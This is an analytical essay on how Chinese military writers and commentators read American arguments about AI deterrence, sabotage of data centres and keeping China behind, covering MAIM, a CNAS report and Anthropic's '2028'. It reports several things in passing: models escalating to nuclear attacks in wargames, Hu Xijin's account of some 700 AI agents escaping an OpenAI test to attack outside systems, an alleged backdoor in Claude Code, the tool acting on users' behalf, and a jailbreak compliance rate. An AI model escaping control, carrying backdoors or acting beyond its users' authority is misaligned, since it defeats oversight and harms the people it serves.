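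A reader can find coercion in MAIM without being misled by a translation. Hendrycks and Khoja write that reluctant states "may still be pressured through deterrence into stabilizing win-win arrangements", which in Schelling's terms is compellence. Threatening to sabotage a recursion that has already begun is also compellence, because the threat is meant to make someone stop. When Rehman and colleagues called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive", Hendrycks and Khoja replied that the bid for dominance was the coercive act and that sabotage was self-defence. Whether that reply holds depends on who is disturbing the balance, and a Chinese strategist would probably say it is the United States, which is ahead in AI and restricts chip sales.

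They say that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it works by pre-emption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran’s nuclear-development efforts". This comparison may not help with Chinese readers. The logic of MAIM applies to any pair of rivals, but in this example the United States does the pre-empting, and a Chinese reader is unlikely to imagine China in that role.

The advice against heavy protection could have the worst effect. If a rival hardens its project and refuses to be open about it, Hendrycks and Khoja say, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival’s belligerent intentions". But a frightened official who has just read that Americans are discussing how to destroy data centres would also be likely to protect them. An American who followed the theory could mistake this fear for hostile intent, when the text had helped to cause the behaviour it warns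 about.

Delaney sees that the theory requires informed readers. His suggestions for people who prefer MAIM to an American race include making China more aware of the risks of racing to superintelligence and more concerned about them, and putting data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. For Americans who prefer to race, he instead suggests protecting the data centres, threatening severe retaliation, and convincing China that the United States won't use its lead to crush it.

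### What two PLA academics wrote before MAIM

The *PLA Daily* essay by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng appeared on 21 January 2025, about six weeks before MAIM, so it can't be a response. But it shows how two well-placed military writers thought about some of the same problems.

Both belong to the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's National Defence University. The university trains the most senior commanders and answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which runs the armed forces. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, the post that translated the essay, describes Hu Xiaofeng as a professor who has held the rank of major general and was the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's military honours. By 2020, Hu's audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on a PLA education platform.

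Officers probably read the essay because its writers are eminent, but that doesn't make it doctrine. *PLA Daily* editors check articles against military and Party positions, so they presumably saw nothing unacceptable in it. They published it on page 7, in a column on AI and warfare that had run more than 70 instalments by April 2023.

Rong and Hu reject the view that AI merely improves existing weapons. Seen that way, they say, today's AI resembles cyberwarfare, which many countries once expected a great deal from but whose importance now looks somewhat exaggerated. They argue that AGI would be different, mainly because it would accelerate science and technology. They also suggest that in a war between unequal sides, the weaker one "may have no opportunity to act at all". This is close to the first step of MAIM, and goes further than most Chinese policy advisers do in public.

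Their low opinion of cyberwarfare may also affect how they read MAIM, whose mildest form of sabotage is a cyberattack. A strategist who shares this opinion would expect little from the mild early steps and might pay more attention to the violent ones.

Rong and Hu argue that AGI would make autonomous weapons faster and let them fight in swarms, so attacks would be powerful and hard to stop. A state that couldn't count on surviving a first strike would then do best to strike first itself. Each side's preparations would alarm the other, even if both only wanted to be safe. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, and Rong and Hu think it would increase the risk of war.

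Rong and Hu also consider whether AGI could help prevent war. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars begin when states misjudge each other's strength or will, and some scholars hope that AGI will prevent such mistakes by improving intelligence. Rong and Hu accept that it would prevent some of them. But they point out that not every war starts with a miscalculation and that AGI is unpredictable and hard to understand. Leaders who trust its forecasts might also become overconfident and take desperate gambles.

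In their work on MAIM, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss attacks on a project before it produces superintelligence, whereas Rong and Hu worry in their essay about attacks made with AGI once it exists. Waiting is dangerous in both cases. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to make this situation stable through warnings and inspections, while Rong and Hu propose no arrangement with the other side. They end by telling officers to learn how to work with AGI and to guard against an adversary's AGI 突袭, the military term for a surprise attack.

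Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI could be the "ultimate deterrent", a weapon too powerful for anyone to use, like nuclear weapons under mutual assured destruction. They doubt it, partly because nobody has practical experience with AGI. States would find its strength hard to judge and could easily overestimate an opponent's. If Rong and Hu are right, MAIM's third requirement, that each side sees the other's progress, would be hard to meet.

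Another reason is a dilemma about control. AGI loses much of its effect as a deterrent if people keep the decision to fire, but giving machines that decision makes human lives depend on something with no connection to them. AGI also acts quickly and without empathy, which leaves little room for the manoeuvring that can end a crisis. In their view, the outcome of a war finally depends on "human nature", by which they mean the culture, history and values behind human judgement.

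Most of the authorities they name are Western. Besides Blainey, they cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said he knew of no case in which something less intelligent controlled something more intelligent, and Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks AI could get people to pull the trigger without needing killer robots. They also mention research "at Cornell University" in which language models launched nuclear attacks in wargames even when given a neutral posture. The translator traced this to researchers at Stanford and other institutions, who posted their paper on a server hosted by Cornell. All five models in that study escalated conflicts.

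These sources are mostly famous warnings that a well-read officer could find in the press. None of the works or people named is associated with the American argument about racing to AGI. Rong and Hu seem to have reached the problem of striking first through military theory and general concern about AI, so such ideas can enter the PLA without coming from Western strategy texts.

Rong and Hu take loss of control seriously in the essay. They ask whether people could supervise an AGI more capable than themselves, and say that AI must remain under human control and be "aligned" with human values. But in the editor's afterword, Ye Chaoyang calls technological development unstoppable and says that whoever best understands where it is going will have the initiative. Neither text suggests that China should slow down if others do.

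The translator found no follow-up to the essay. In 2025 and 2026, PLA writing on AI turned to practical matters such as procurement, command systems and the use of DeepSeek's models. The two professors may have been unusual, or the discussion may have continued where outsiders can't see it. Outsiders were slow to notice even this essay, so the lack of a known follow-up is weak evidence that none exists.

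### An American report and its Chinese headlines

In September 2026, *Superpowers and AGI* prompted Chinese writers to say much more about strikes on data centres. The report is by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, who worked on national security in the Obama administration. It came out on 27 August. Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September, and the next day the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong newspaper, ran a story about strikes.

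Most of the Chinese reaction traces back to that story. The nationalist commentary site Guancha published *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* ("'Extremely reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres") on the morning of 4 September. 华侨网, a site for Chinese readers in Canada, reposted it the same day and changed "attacking" in the headline to "military strikes". On 5 September, Kankan News said in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* ("AI expert: Wild talk of attacking Chinese data centres is because the US is getting anxious") that the report had exposed America's "black hand". The expert was Peng Jiahao of a Shanghai AI research institute.

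Guancha's article is more careful than its headline. Its account of Stokes's view, that American agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such action, matches the English story as quoted by ludditus in *Quick Luddite Notes*. It notes that a think-tank report is not a government decision, but adds that open discussion of strikes poisons the atmosphere. The word "reckless" comes from the American arms analyst William Hartung, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers. Guancha also describes the data centres as civilian infrastructure and AGI as a technology that exists only in theory.

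The article distorts Stokes's argument mainly by omission. Stokes recommends that the United States set up diplomatic channels on AI with its allies and with China, with AGI on the agenda. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring either country geopolitical dominance. Guancha mentions diplomacy only as one item in a list of measures for stopping China. Chinese summaries of *AI 2027* and of Amodei's essay tended to drop the hostile passages, but here an editor kept the hostile passage and dropped the offer of talks, perhaps because the piece was political news for a nationalist audience and not a technology story.

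American coverage was about as harsh. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, mocked Stokes's "brilliant idea" of bombing the data centres "to smithereens". He also quoted a less alarming passage, where Stokes says that cyberattacks on AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". So the anger in the Chinese articles was partly a reaction to an alarming story that also annoyed Americans.

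### What Hu Xijin made of it

Hu Xijin, the former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times* and one of China's best-known commentators, wrote about the report on 13 September in *美方极力想窒息中国，自己却突然大岔气了* ("The US is doing all it can to suffocate China, but has suddenly got a stitch itself"). He said that Stokes openly discussed "preventive" strikes on Chinese data centres to stop China reaching AGI first, and he called this very brazen incitement.

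Stokes does discuss such strikes, including strikes before China has AGI, but "incitement" goes too far. None of the nine recommendations in the summary of CNAS's report mentions strikes. The closest is a proposal to rehearse the circumstances in which Washington might step in to keep China from reaching AGI. The French technology site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes Stokes as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. He has also said that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed.

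Hu's readers still have reason to worry. Stokes wants the American government to rehearse intervention and its agencies to gather the necessary intelligence, which is how a state prepares an option it hopes not to use. A PLA planner would have to take that seriously, even with all the caveats. However, the government hasn't adopted the idea, and Stokes now speaks for a think tank.

Guancha had warned its readers not to confuse a think tank with the government. Hu blurs that distinction by introducing Stokes as a former White House official and placing him among serving officials, which makes one analyst's scenario look like part of a government campaign. According to Hu, the deputy director of the CIA had called Chinese AI companies legitimate targets for espionage, Trump's AI adviser had given America three to six months to act, and the treasury secretary had said there would be no tomorrow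 for America if China won.

Only one paragraph of the post is about strikes. Hu mostly discusses a call that American AI leaders made the day before to control the pace of AI. He suspects they are trying to set everyone else's pace. He compares American AI to a huge brain on a feeble body, short of electricity, factories and useful work. He says Chinese AI is growing a body along with its brain, with 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025 and more than 900 million expected in 2026.

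Hu also rejects the idea, which he attributes to Americans, that AGI is a decisive threshold and whoever crosses it first will control everything. This idea makes sabotage seem worthwhile. He points to a recent incident in which, by his account, some 700 AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test and worked together to attack outside systems, and he asks where the threshold is if that wasn't AGI. He thinks AGI will arrive gradually, in a transition that depends on power, supply chains and industry.

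Hu takes the talk of strikes as proof of American hostility, but he doesn't share the fear that would give China a reason to threaten strikes of its own or to accept limits in return for safety. A deterrent is supposed to make its reader more cautious, but Hu becomes more confident because he believes that Americans threaten China when they are losing.

Hu's post and Guancha's article show only some of the signs of a threat reading. Both cite the passages about sabotage and omit the conditional offers, but neither calls for China to protect its data centres or speed up its own AGI research, as an alarmed strategist might. Both are commentaries for a large public, and may be better evidence of which American ideas anger people in China than of what the PLA is doing in response.

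Hendrycks and Khoja raise a similar question to Hu's about the threshold, even though they defend MAIM. They say that threatening sabotage over a "vacuous" threshold like AGI would not shape a rival's expectations, and prefer to tie the threat to a recursion. Stokes's scenario, however, is about AGI. The term is even vaguer in Chinese, where 通用人工智能 can mean general-purpose AI. A reader who takes it that way could conclude that Americans are considering attacks on the data centres behind ordinary chatbots.

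### The bomb as an analogy

Americans who write about AI deterrence often compare AI to nuclear weapons. MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, and Stokes wants policymakers to study AGI as an earlier generation studied the bomb. Kankan News and Guancha repeated Stokes's comparison. It made him sound more warlike in an article about bombing China, though he seems to have meant that officials should understand the technology before making policy about it.

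MAIM's defenders use the comparison with mutual assured destruction less than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction works by retaliation, whereas MAIM requires neither retaliation nor a surviving arsenal, because the sabotage comes before the weapon exists. Hendrycks and Khoja call the parallel a teaching aid, but it could mislead a Chinese strategist. Someone who expects MAIM to resemble the nuclear balance will look for a way to make China's AI survive an attack, as its missiles are meant to, and MAIM's proponents would regard that as destabilising.

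A Guancha columnist drew a different lesson from the bomb. Zhou Deyu (2026), in *AI的“奥本海默时刻”？* ("AI's 'Oppenheimer moment'?"), starts from an outage that stopped three large American AI companies for more than three hours on 3 September, and from the Trump administration's Genesis Mission, which supporters compare to the Manhattan Project. He argues that the United States beat Germany to the bomb because it had the industry to build one, not because it understood nuclear fission first. Germany's lead in rockets didn't save it. Zhou writes that the United States is no longer the leading industrial country, and that everyone knows where a project like Los Alamos could now be built as quickly.

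Zhou sees AI as essentially no different from earlier technologies. He says that in the war with Iran, AI could not supply the American military with ammunition it didn't have, and he compares the belief that AI will solve everything to the old fad for radium as a health tonic. If he is right, nobody gains lasting dominance from having the best model, and destroying a data centre would be a poor way to stop a country with China's manufacturing capacity.

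Zhou's history explains how countries get the bomb better than it explains what the bomb does for them. Industry helped the United States build it first, but the weapon then changed what every other state could safely do, including states with large armies and plenty of steel. Supporters of MAIM could add that the AI they worry about, unlike a bomb, would design its own successor. Zhou also overlooks that if material resources decide the outcome, as he argues, China's shortage of advanced chips is a serious weakness.

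China's own bomb program may be a closer precedent for talk of preventive strikes. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, describes how the Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear facilities and sounded out Moscow about joint action. The Soviet leadership wasn't interested, Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. In 1969, during a border conflict, Soviet officials hinted to Americans that they might attack the facilities, but they did not. A Chinese strategist could conclude that foreign talk of preventive strikes often doesn't lead to an attack. The strategist could also conclude that the dangerous period is before a weapon is finished, and that a country should therefore work quickly and in secret.

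## How arguments for keeping China behind are read

Arguments for keeping China behind are addressed to Washington, but people in Beijing also read them. The fullest recent example is Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, dated 14 May 2026. ThePrint noted that it appeared while President Trump was in China to meet Xi Jinping. By the end of August, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster was citing Anthropic's behaviour while setting out terms for AI talks between the US and Chinese governments.

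### Why Anthropic wants a large lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that the political system that produces the most advanced AI will shape the rules for using it. The company's main fear is repression, since dictators have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and AI could do that work instead. Anthropic also expects governments to put new capabilities to military use within weeks, an assumption that Jeffrey Ding disputed in ChinAI. The company gives the example of its own model Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws without human help. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

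Anthropic argues for tighter controls on the grounds that an advantage in chips compounds, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet it puts the best Chinese models only several months behind, which it attributes to Chinese talent and two loopholes. Chinese companies smuggle American chips or rent them in foreign data centres, and they use distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic wants Washington to close both loopholes and promote American AI abroad, which it thinks could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

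Anthropic gives two reasons why keeping China behind would make AI safer. The first is that in a close race, companies in both countries would be tempted to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate. The second is that Chinese laboratories are less careful. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations by 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

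Anthropic says it supports safety talks with Chinese AI experts and expects those talks to go best when America is far ahead. In its preferred scenario, that lead gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, trade and strategic competition.

The safety argument is reasonable up to a point, because a company with a year's lead can delay without losing it, unlike a company with a week's lead. But the extra time helps only if Americans use it to be more careful. Anthropic doesn't commit itself or anyone else to doing so, and American companies would still be racing each other. The argument about engagement is weaker. Aschenbrenner at least described what China would get in return for accepting an American victory. Anthropic names no step that Beijing could take to have the controls relaxed, so a Chinese official looking for restraint that China could match would find only an invitation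 to talk from a weaker position.

Anthropic expects Chinese objections and discounts them, saying that the people in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media who hope to influence American policymakers. But an engineer had made one of the most detailed objections more than a year earlier.

### An engineer's reply

Dario Amodei made the case for chip controls in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American companies. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* translates a rebuttal that circulated widely on WeChat among Chinese engineers and investors. According to the rebuttal's author, Amodei thought that China's access to millions of advanced chips in 2026 and 2027 would decide whether America led alone or faced a long arms race.

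The engineer accepts that export controls would delay some Chinese breakthroughs, but denies that they could settle the outcome. He thinks AI is less like nuclear weapons than like energy or cloud computing, which many countries build up gradually with capital, supply chains and skilled people. He cites DeepSeek as evidence. He says the company refined known techniques until they became cheap, without inventing a new kind of AI, and that any team with enough money and good engineers could have done the same from published research, even without OpenAI's outputs.

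This is the best Chinese answer to the argument itself, since most later critics wrote about Anthropic's motives. But the engineer, like the Chinese speakers who cite past catch-ups, doesn't consider that AI may design its own successors, which could make even a delay matter a great deal.

Others in the same WeChat groups thought Amodei was partly right but small-minded. One wrote, "Blowing out someone else’s candle won’t make yours shine any brighter." An intellectual property lawyer doubted that training on another model's outputs would count as copying under copyright law.

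Amodei repeated his views in an interview with ChinaTalk soon afterwards. ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* found that several WeChat accounts had translated the interview in full, including his criticism of authoritarian government. One translation disappeared, but others stayed up. Editors were more cautious with his essay a year later, and some removed his references to the Party.

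Suspicion of Amodei's motives was already common. One account told readers to beware of people who use AI safety "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony". An investment account, 子川投资笔记, took his reasoning more seriously. In its summary, Amodei wants a lead so that America has time to make its technology safe, and says America could concentrate on safety if China were weak. The author objected that this implicitly holds China responsible for risks that American companies choose to take. This is a good objection, because those companies would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry.

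### The quarrel with the Pentagon

On 23 February 2026, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic to let the military use its AI model, Claude, without the company's restrictions. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Within days, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label Washington had previously kept for companies from hostile countries. On the day of Hegseth's demand, Anthropic had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of distilling Claude on an industrial scale.

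ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* reports that most Chinese commentators enjoyed the irony. Several outlets called the accusation "the thief crying thief" because Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data without permission. The technology site 36Kr argued that Anthropic was invoking the Chinese threat to win its contract dispute. The dates fit that theory, but an investigation of three companies probably began well before the meeting at the Pentagon.

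The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* reports that several other commentators argue an American company invites state control when it calls its product vital to national security. The researcher Gao Lingyun described national security as a political tool for making companies serve the government's interests. The Atlantic Council notes that Beijing benefits from presenting American AI policy as chaotic, but it also thinks the commentators have found a real contradiction.

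One sympathetic column, by Xinzhi Observatory (心智观察所) on Guancha, argued that Amodei's quarrels with Beijing and the Pentagon came from the same belief. In ChinaTalk's translation, the column gives his central claim as "highly capable AI is inherently dangerous", whoever controls it. Without limits, any owner could turn it into a tool of mass surveillance or an autonomous weapon. The column traced this belief to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and to the movement's concern for the distant future. It acknowledged that Anthropic had joined in America's technological rivalry with China, but said the company did so out of fear that dangerous capabilities would spread, and that it "draws red lines in both directions".

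This reading explains why Anthropic would refuse a powerful customer, which patriotism or profit alone doesn't. It fits the company's views on China less well. Amodei fears powerful AI in anyone's hands, but most of all in the Party's, and *2028*, which Anthropic published two and a half months later, treats which country leads as central. The red lines are also less symmetrical than the column suggests. Fudan University's researchers noted in June that the lines mainly protect Americans. The surveillance ban covers only Americans, and neither line excludes foreign intelligence work.

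A company's statements are usually easier to believe when it has made a sacrifice to back them up, and Anthropic has done so at least twice. It gave up revenue by refusing the Pentagon, which gave Americans a reason to trust its promises about domestic surveillance. It had also given up revenue in September 2025, when it stopped serving Chinese-controlled companies, so Chinese readers had reason to believe that it meant what it said about keeping China behind.

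### From a business motive to an "American disease"

The science ministry's *Science and Technology Daily* answered *2028* within a week. Tang and Hu (2026), in *Anthropic's Bid to Curb China's AI Sector Serves Its Own Business Interests*, accused Anthropic in three sentences of protecting its business. Liang and Hu (2026) wrote a longer article, *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety*, for the issue of 30 May. The newspaper's website carries a version under the same title (Science and Technology Daily, 2026), dated 10 June and credited to "Staff Reporters". A search therefore turns up three responses, but there were only two, and Hu co-wrote both.

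The longer article gives the best version of the commercial explanation, arguing that Anthropic wants to make Chinese companies look dependent on American chips and models, and to have the US government restrict those companies and help Anthropic win customers abroad. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had advertised for "geopolitical analysts", at up to $295,000 a year, to brief officials on AI competition. By one American estimate, its models also cost two to three times as much to use as OpenAI's and dozens of times as much as DeepSeek's.

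These facts give Anthropic a motive, and all three of its policy requests would help it sell more, but it could still be right about the policies. The newspaper does not discuss repression or the dangers of a close race, and it complains that Anthropic proposed tougher measures "rather than advocating dialogue and cooperation". Anthropic had advocated dialogue, though on terms that Beijing would dislike.

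Anthropic's decision to turn away Chinese customers is also hard to explain by commercial motives alone. A defender of the commercial explanation could reply that the decision was good marketing. Weijin Research, an independent Chinese analysis firm, had already described the company's safety-first principle as a commercial moat, especially with businesses and governments. That may well be true, but if even giving up revenue counts as commercially motivated, nothing Anthropic does could count against the explanation.

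People's Daily Online's *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026) applies a similar explanation to the whole industry. It cites an American magazine's report that a group linked to technology investors was offering influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat. The article presents these videos, an American intelligence assessment and hearings in Congress as a single chain of messages. The evidence for paid influencers is good, but the article doesn't show that anyone coordinated them with the intelligence agencies. One of the investors it names, Greg Brockman, co-founded OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, so the American companies in this supposed chain are also rivals.

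All of these articles appeared in English, probably for foreign readers. Two pieces in Chinese that August dealt more with the American state and American weakness. The sample is small, but Chinese writers may find it easier to share a suspicion of lobbying with foreigners than a theory of American decline.

On 6 August the news site Huanqiu published *美前国防官员撰文炒作“中国AI威胁”* (2026) ("Former US defence official writes article hyping 'China AI threat'"). Michael Sulmeyer, the official, had run cyber policy at the Pentagon and now teaches at Georgetown University. He had warned in *Foreign Affairs* that China was close to having a model like Mythos, and that such models might soon let a single attacker do widespread physical damage. He recommended pre-emptive measures, more resilient defences and joint action with allies.

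Huanqiu asked Wang Yiwei, a professor of international relations at Renmin University, to respond. Wang said the United States was anxious because China had broken its monopoly, and that Chinese open models had "smashed America's rice bowl", meaning its livelihood. He also used the phrase about the thief, but on military grounds, saying that the United States had used AI extensively in its war with Iran and that its armed forces had long been tied to Silicon Valley.

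Wang advises China to stay independent and keep releasing open models, which is a typical response to a threat. But Huanqiu also reports his view that open models carry security risks and that China should control these risks through rules and cooperation. Anthropic has a similar concern, though Wang doesn't make the connection.

The account Yuyuantantian went further on 30 August. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) describes the account as affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV and often used to signal official thinking. Xi was due in the United States on 24 September, and officials expected to hold talks on AI before then. The post is therefore better evidence of the government's views than an ordinary newspaper article, though such accounts don't always speak for the leadership.

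玉渊谭天's *Anthropic得了美国病* (2026) ("Anthropic has contracted the American disease") begins with Amodei's hopes that AI will cure diseases and end poverty. The author portrays him as an idealist who thinks engineers are designing the society of the future. The author says this conviction led Anthropic to collect users' data without permission and to let its programming tool, Claude Code, make decisions on users' behalf. Earlier that summer, China's industry ministry had alleged that the tool had a backdoor.

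The "disease," according to the post, is that nobody in America restrained the company. The author says Washington weakened its plan to review new models before release, cutting the review period from 90 days to 30 and keeping the review voluntary, while investors excused whatever promised a return. The author also cites an older essay in which Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies control the chip supply, use AI to gain a military advantage, and offer benefits to countries that join. The author concludes that a private company was planning the world's AI order and had reserved a leading place for itself.

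Yuyuantantian treats Amodei as sincere. The post says that Anthropic "sincerely believes" it is right and that this lack of doubt is the greatest danger. Xinzhi Observatory had seen Anthropic's sincerity as a reason to judge it less harshly. For Yuyuantantian, it makes the company more threatening, because someone who believes an argument is harder to bargain with than someone using it to sell a product.

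The post also makes the clearest case that America is losing its lead. The author says Anthropic is in a hurry because time is not on its side. A Stanford report had put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2.7%, and American cloud companies were reportedly negotiating to offer the Chinese model Kimi K3. Anthropic also thinks time is short, but it expects the gap in computing power to grow. The 2.7% figure is weak evidence of how close the two countries are, because a small difference in test scores can correspond to many months of work, and scores for public models leave out systems that companies have not released.

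Near the end, the author sets two conditions for talks. The two sides must together distinguish real security threats from ordinary competition, and America must first show that its safety rules bind its own companies, with disclosure and outside audits. Between these demands, the author makes an offer: capabilities that could cause serious harm "can be jointly tested and jointly restricted". The version of Bloomberg's story that an Indian newspaper carried reports the demands but leaves out that sentence. A few days later, Guancha treated Jacob Stokes's report in much the same way.

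### When a company's essay counts as American policy

The post moves easily from an essay by Amodei to the US negotiating position. Its author says that what Washington calls control would make China accept an order that American companies had helped define. Other Chinese writers have tried to show how a private company gained so much influence.

The most elaborate attempt is a series on Guancha. Its fifth part, republished on the portal NetEase (网易), is *起底Anthropic（五）远渡重洋的“好奇宝宝* (2026) ("Exposing Anthropic, part five: the 'curious baby' from across the ocean"). It describes how Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, paid $55 million to set up CSET in 2019. Saif Khan, a CSET analyst, argued in 2020 that America and its allies could keep China dependent on them for advanced chips. He later joined President Biden's National Security Council and worked on the chip controls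 of 2022 and 2023. Guancha says the technical limits in those rules came from CSET's research.

Khan's career gives a Chinese analyst a fair reason to treat American policy papers as early drafts of policy. But his career involves CSET and the Biden administration, and the connection to Anthropic is mainly through donors and acquaintances, especially Amodei's friendship with the foundation's former head, Holden Karnofsky. None of this shows that Anthropic's 2026 proposals were the plans of a Republican government.

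Xinzhi Observatory, the column behind this series, had written sympathetically about Anthropic in the spring and found its fear of AI sincere. By November the column was describing Anthropic as a political machine, though different contributors may have written the two pieces.

The series could also make it harder for foreigners to learn what Chinese experts think, because researchers who believe it will say less to foreign visitors. It warns that "knowing China has never meant being friendly to China." It says that Helen Toner, who spent nine months in China before helping to start CSET, won people's trust with her friendly manner, and that what people said over dinner and showed in laboratories later became raw material for intelligence work.

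There is more direct evidence about Anthropic and the government. The table draws on Fudan University's article and Cailian Press's *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) ("US AI giants launch battle for Washington connections").

| Date | Cooperation | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| June and July 2025 | Special Claude models for national security agencies; a Pentagon contract | |
| February 2026 | | Trump's ban on federal use; the supply-chain label |
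| April 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly still using Mythos | |
| 5 June 2026 | Report that six Anthropic engineers are helping the NSA, including with offensive cyber operations | |
| 12 June 2026 | | Order to cut off all foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models |
| By October 2026 | At least two former Trump officials appointed during the year, one of them to the board | |

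Chinese writers have put a lot of emphasis on the first column. Phoenix TV's *美国AI巨头成为情报中心* (2026) ("US AI giant becomes an intelligence centre") relayed a mainland report about three Anthropic job advertisements that favoured applicants with fluent Mandarin or Russian and a top-secret clearance. The report concluded that Anthropic gathers data from around the world to define threats, then turns its safety standard into America's. The advertisements suggest that the company wants people from the intelligence services, but not that those services write its essays. A company that investigates hackers also needs staff who can read what the hackers write.

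Some of the material is American. On 25 November, Guancha published *深扒Anthropic如何把“造福全人类”做成华盛顿生意* (2026) ("How Anthropic turned 'benefiting all humanity' into a Washington business"), which NetEase (网易) also carried. It is a translation of *Anthropic Is Already Part of the Security Establishment* (2026), from the left-wing American magazine Jacobin. The article is about the trust that will choose most of Anthropic's board. One of the trust's four current members is Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS. CNAS had published Stokes's report on AGI, so a reader who remembered the Chinese headlines about it could connect Anthropic to talk of bombing Chinese data centres. That would be misleading, because Fontaine's position doesn't make Anthropic responsible for what a CNAS researcher writes.

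The conflicts are just as well documented, and Chinese journalists reported them at length. After the order of 12 June, *Anthropic安全叙事崩盘，内部员工慌了？* (2026) ("Anthropic's safety narrative collapses: are its staff panicking?"), published by 新智元 (AI Era), compared the company's warnings to a boomerang. It argued that a government which is repeatedly told that a model is a world-shaking weapon will naturally treat it as one. In its account, the state took Anthropic's claims seriously and then acted against the company.

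The Yuyuantantian post presents Anthropic's conflict with the Pentagon as part of the company's growing influence. According to the post, when the two couldn't agree, Anthropic moved from serving the government to shaping its rules, and spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. That is plausible, but Anthropic wouldn't have to spend so much on persuading the government if it already spoke for it.

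Comparing the proposals with government policy is more useful than counting connections. Anthropic asked for three things in *2028*. The administration was already doing two of them, promoting American AI abroad and opposing distillation, on which it had issued a memo. A Chinese reader could fairly take those passages as a guide to American policy. The third was tighter chip controls, but Washington had recently agreed to sell China some advanced chips, and Anthropic was warning against looser controls. That request was therefore evidence of what the government had not yet decided to do.

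US agencies also differ in how they read proposals and which policies they pursue. The NSA reportedly kept using Mythos after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk. A careful analyst in Beijing would have to ask which agency wants a given proposal and whether that agency can get it adopted.

### What each explanation leads a reader to expect

| Explanation | Clearest Chinese statement | Hardest fact to explain | What a reader would expect |
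|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial self-interest | Science and Technology Daily | Anthropic turned away Chinese customers | More lobbying, and less of it if the company can profit in other ways |
| Service to the US state | Guancha's series | The government punished Anthropic twice in 2026 | The company's proposals to become policy |
| Sincere fear of powerful AI | Xinzhi Observatory, in the spring | The company singles out the Communist Party | Some interest in shared limits |
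| American decline | Yuyuantantian | The gap in advanced chips is still wide | American pressure to fade as China catches up |

More than one of these explanations can be partly true at once. A person can sincerely fear Chinese AI, own shares in a company that would gain from restricting it, and employ former officials to make the case. To someone in Beijing deciding how to respond, a joint limit on AI looks worth exploring for its own sake only if the fear is sincere. State-linked writers have used that explanation the least of the four, except as a charge of fanaticism.

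Irene Zhang, who writes for ChinaTalk, suggests why in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026). She argues that political analysts in Beijing study balance sheets and opinion polls and look for a coordinated plot, so they often miss Americans' convictions and their disagreements with each other. At a conference in Seoul, she told a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years that Amodei wanted export controls because he believed in democracy and in the power of AI. The attendee couldn't believe that was the whole reason. One conversation is weak evidence, and Chinese commentators did notice American disagreements when they covered the Pentagon dispute. But few of them seem to have considered that Amodei might mean what he says.

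Zhang sees a different reaction among Chinese engineers, who until recently thought they shared a project with their American counterparts. On 13 September the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Liu expects AI to take over much of his work soon, but sees no point in slowing down, because other companies would carry on. He stays at DeepSeek because it gives powerful models to everyone.

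Liu's reasoning closely resembles Amodei's. Each thinks the wrong people may get the most powerful AI first and concludes that his own side has to keep building. The post spread widely, and several large Chinese outlets covered it sympathetically. The post is some of the best evidence that American arguments for a lead can strengthen the case for racing for people who build Chinese AI, although Liu was responding to Anthropic's whole record rather than to one essay.

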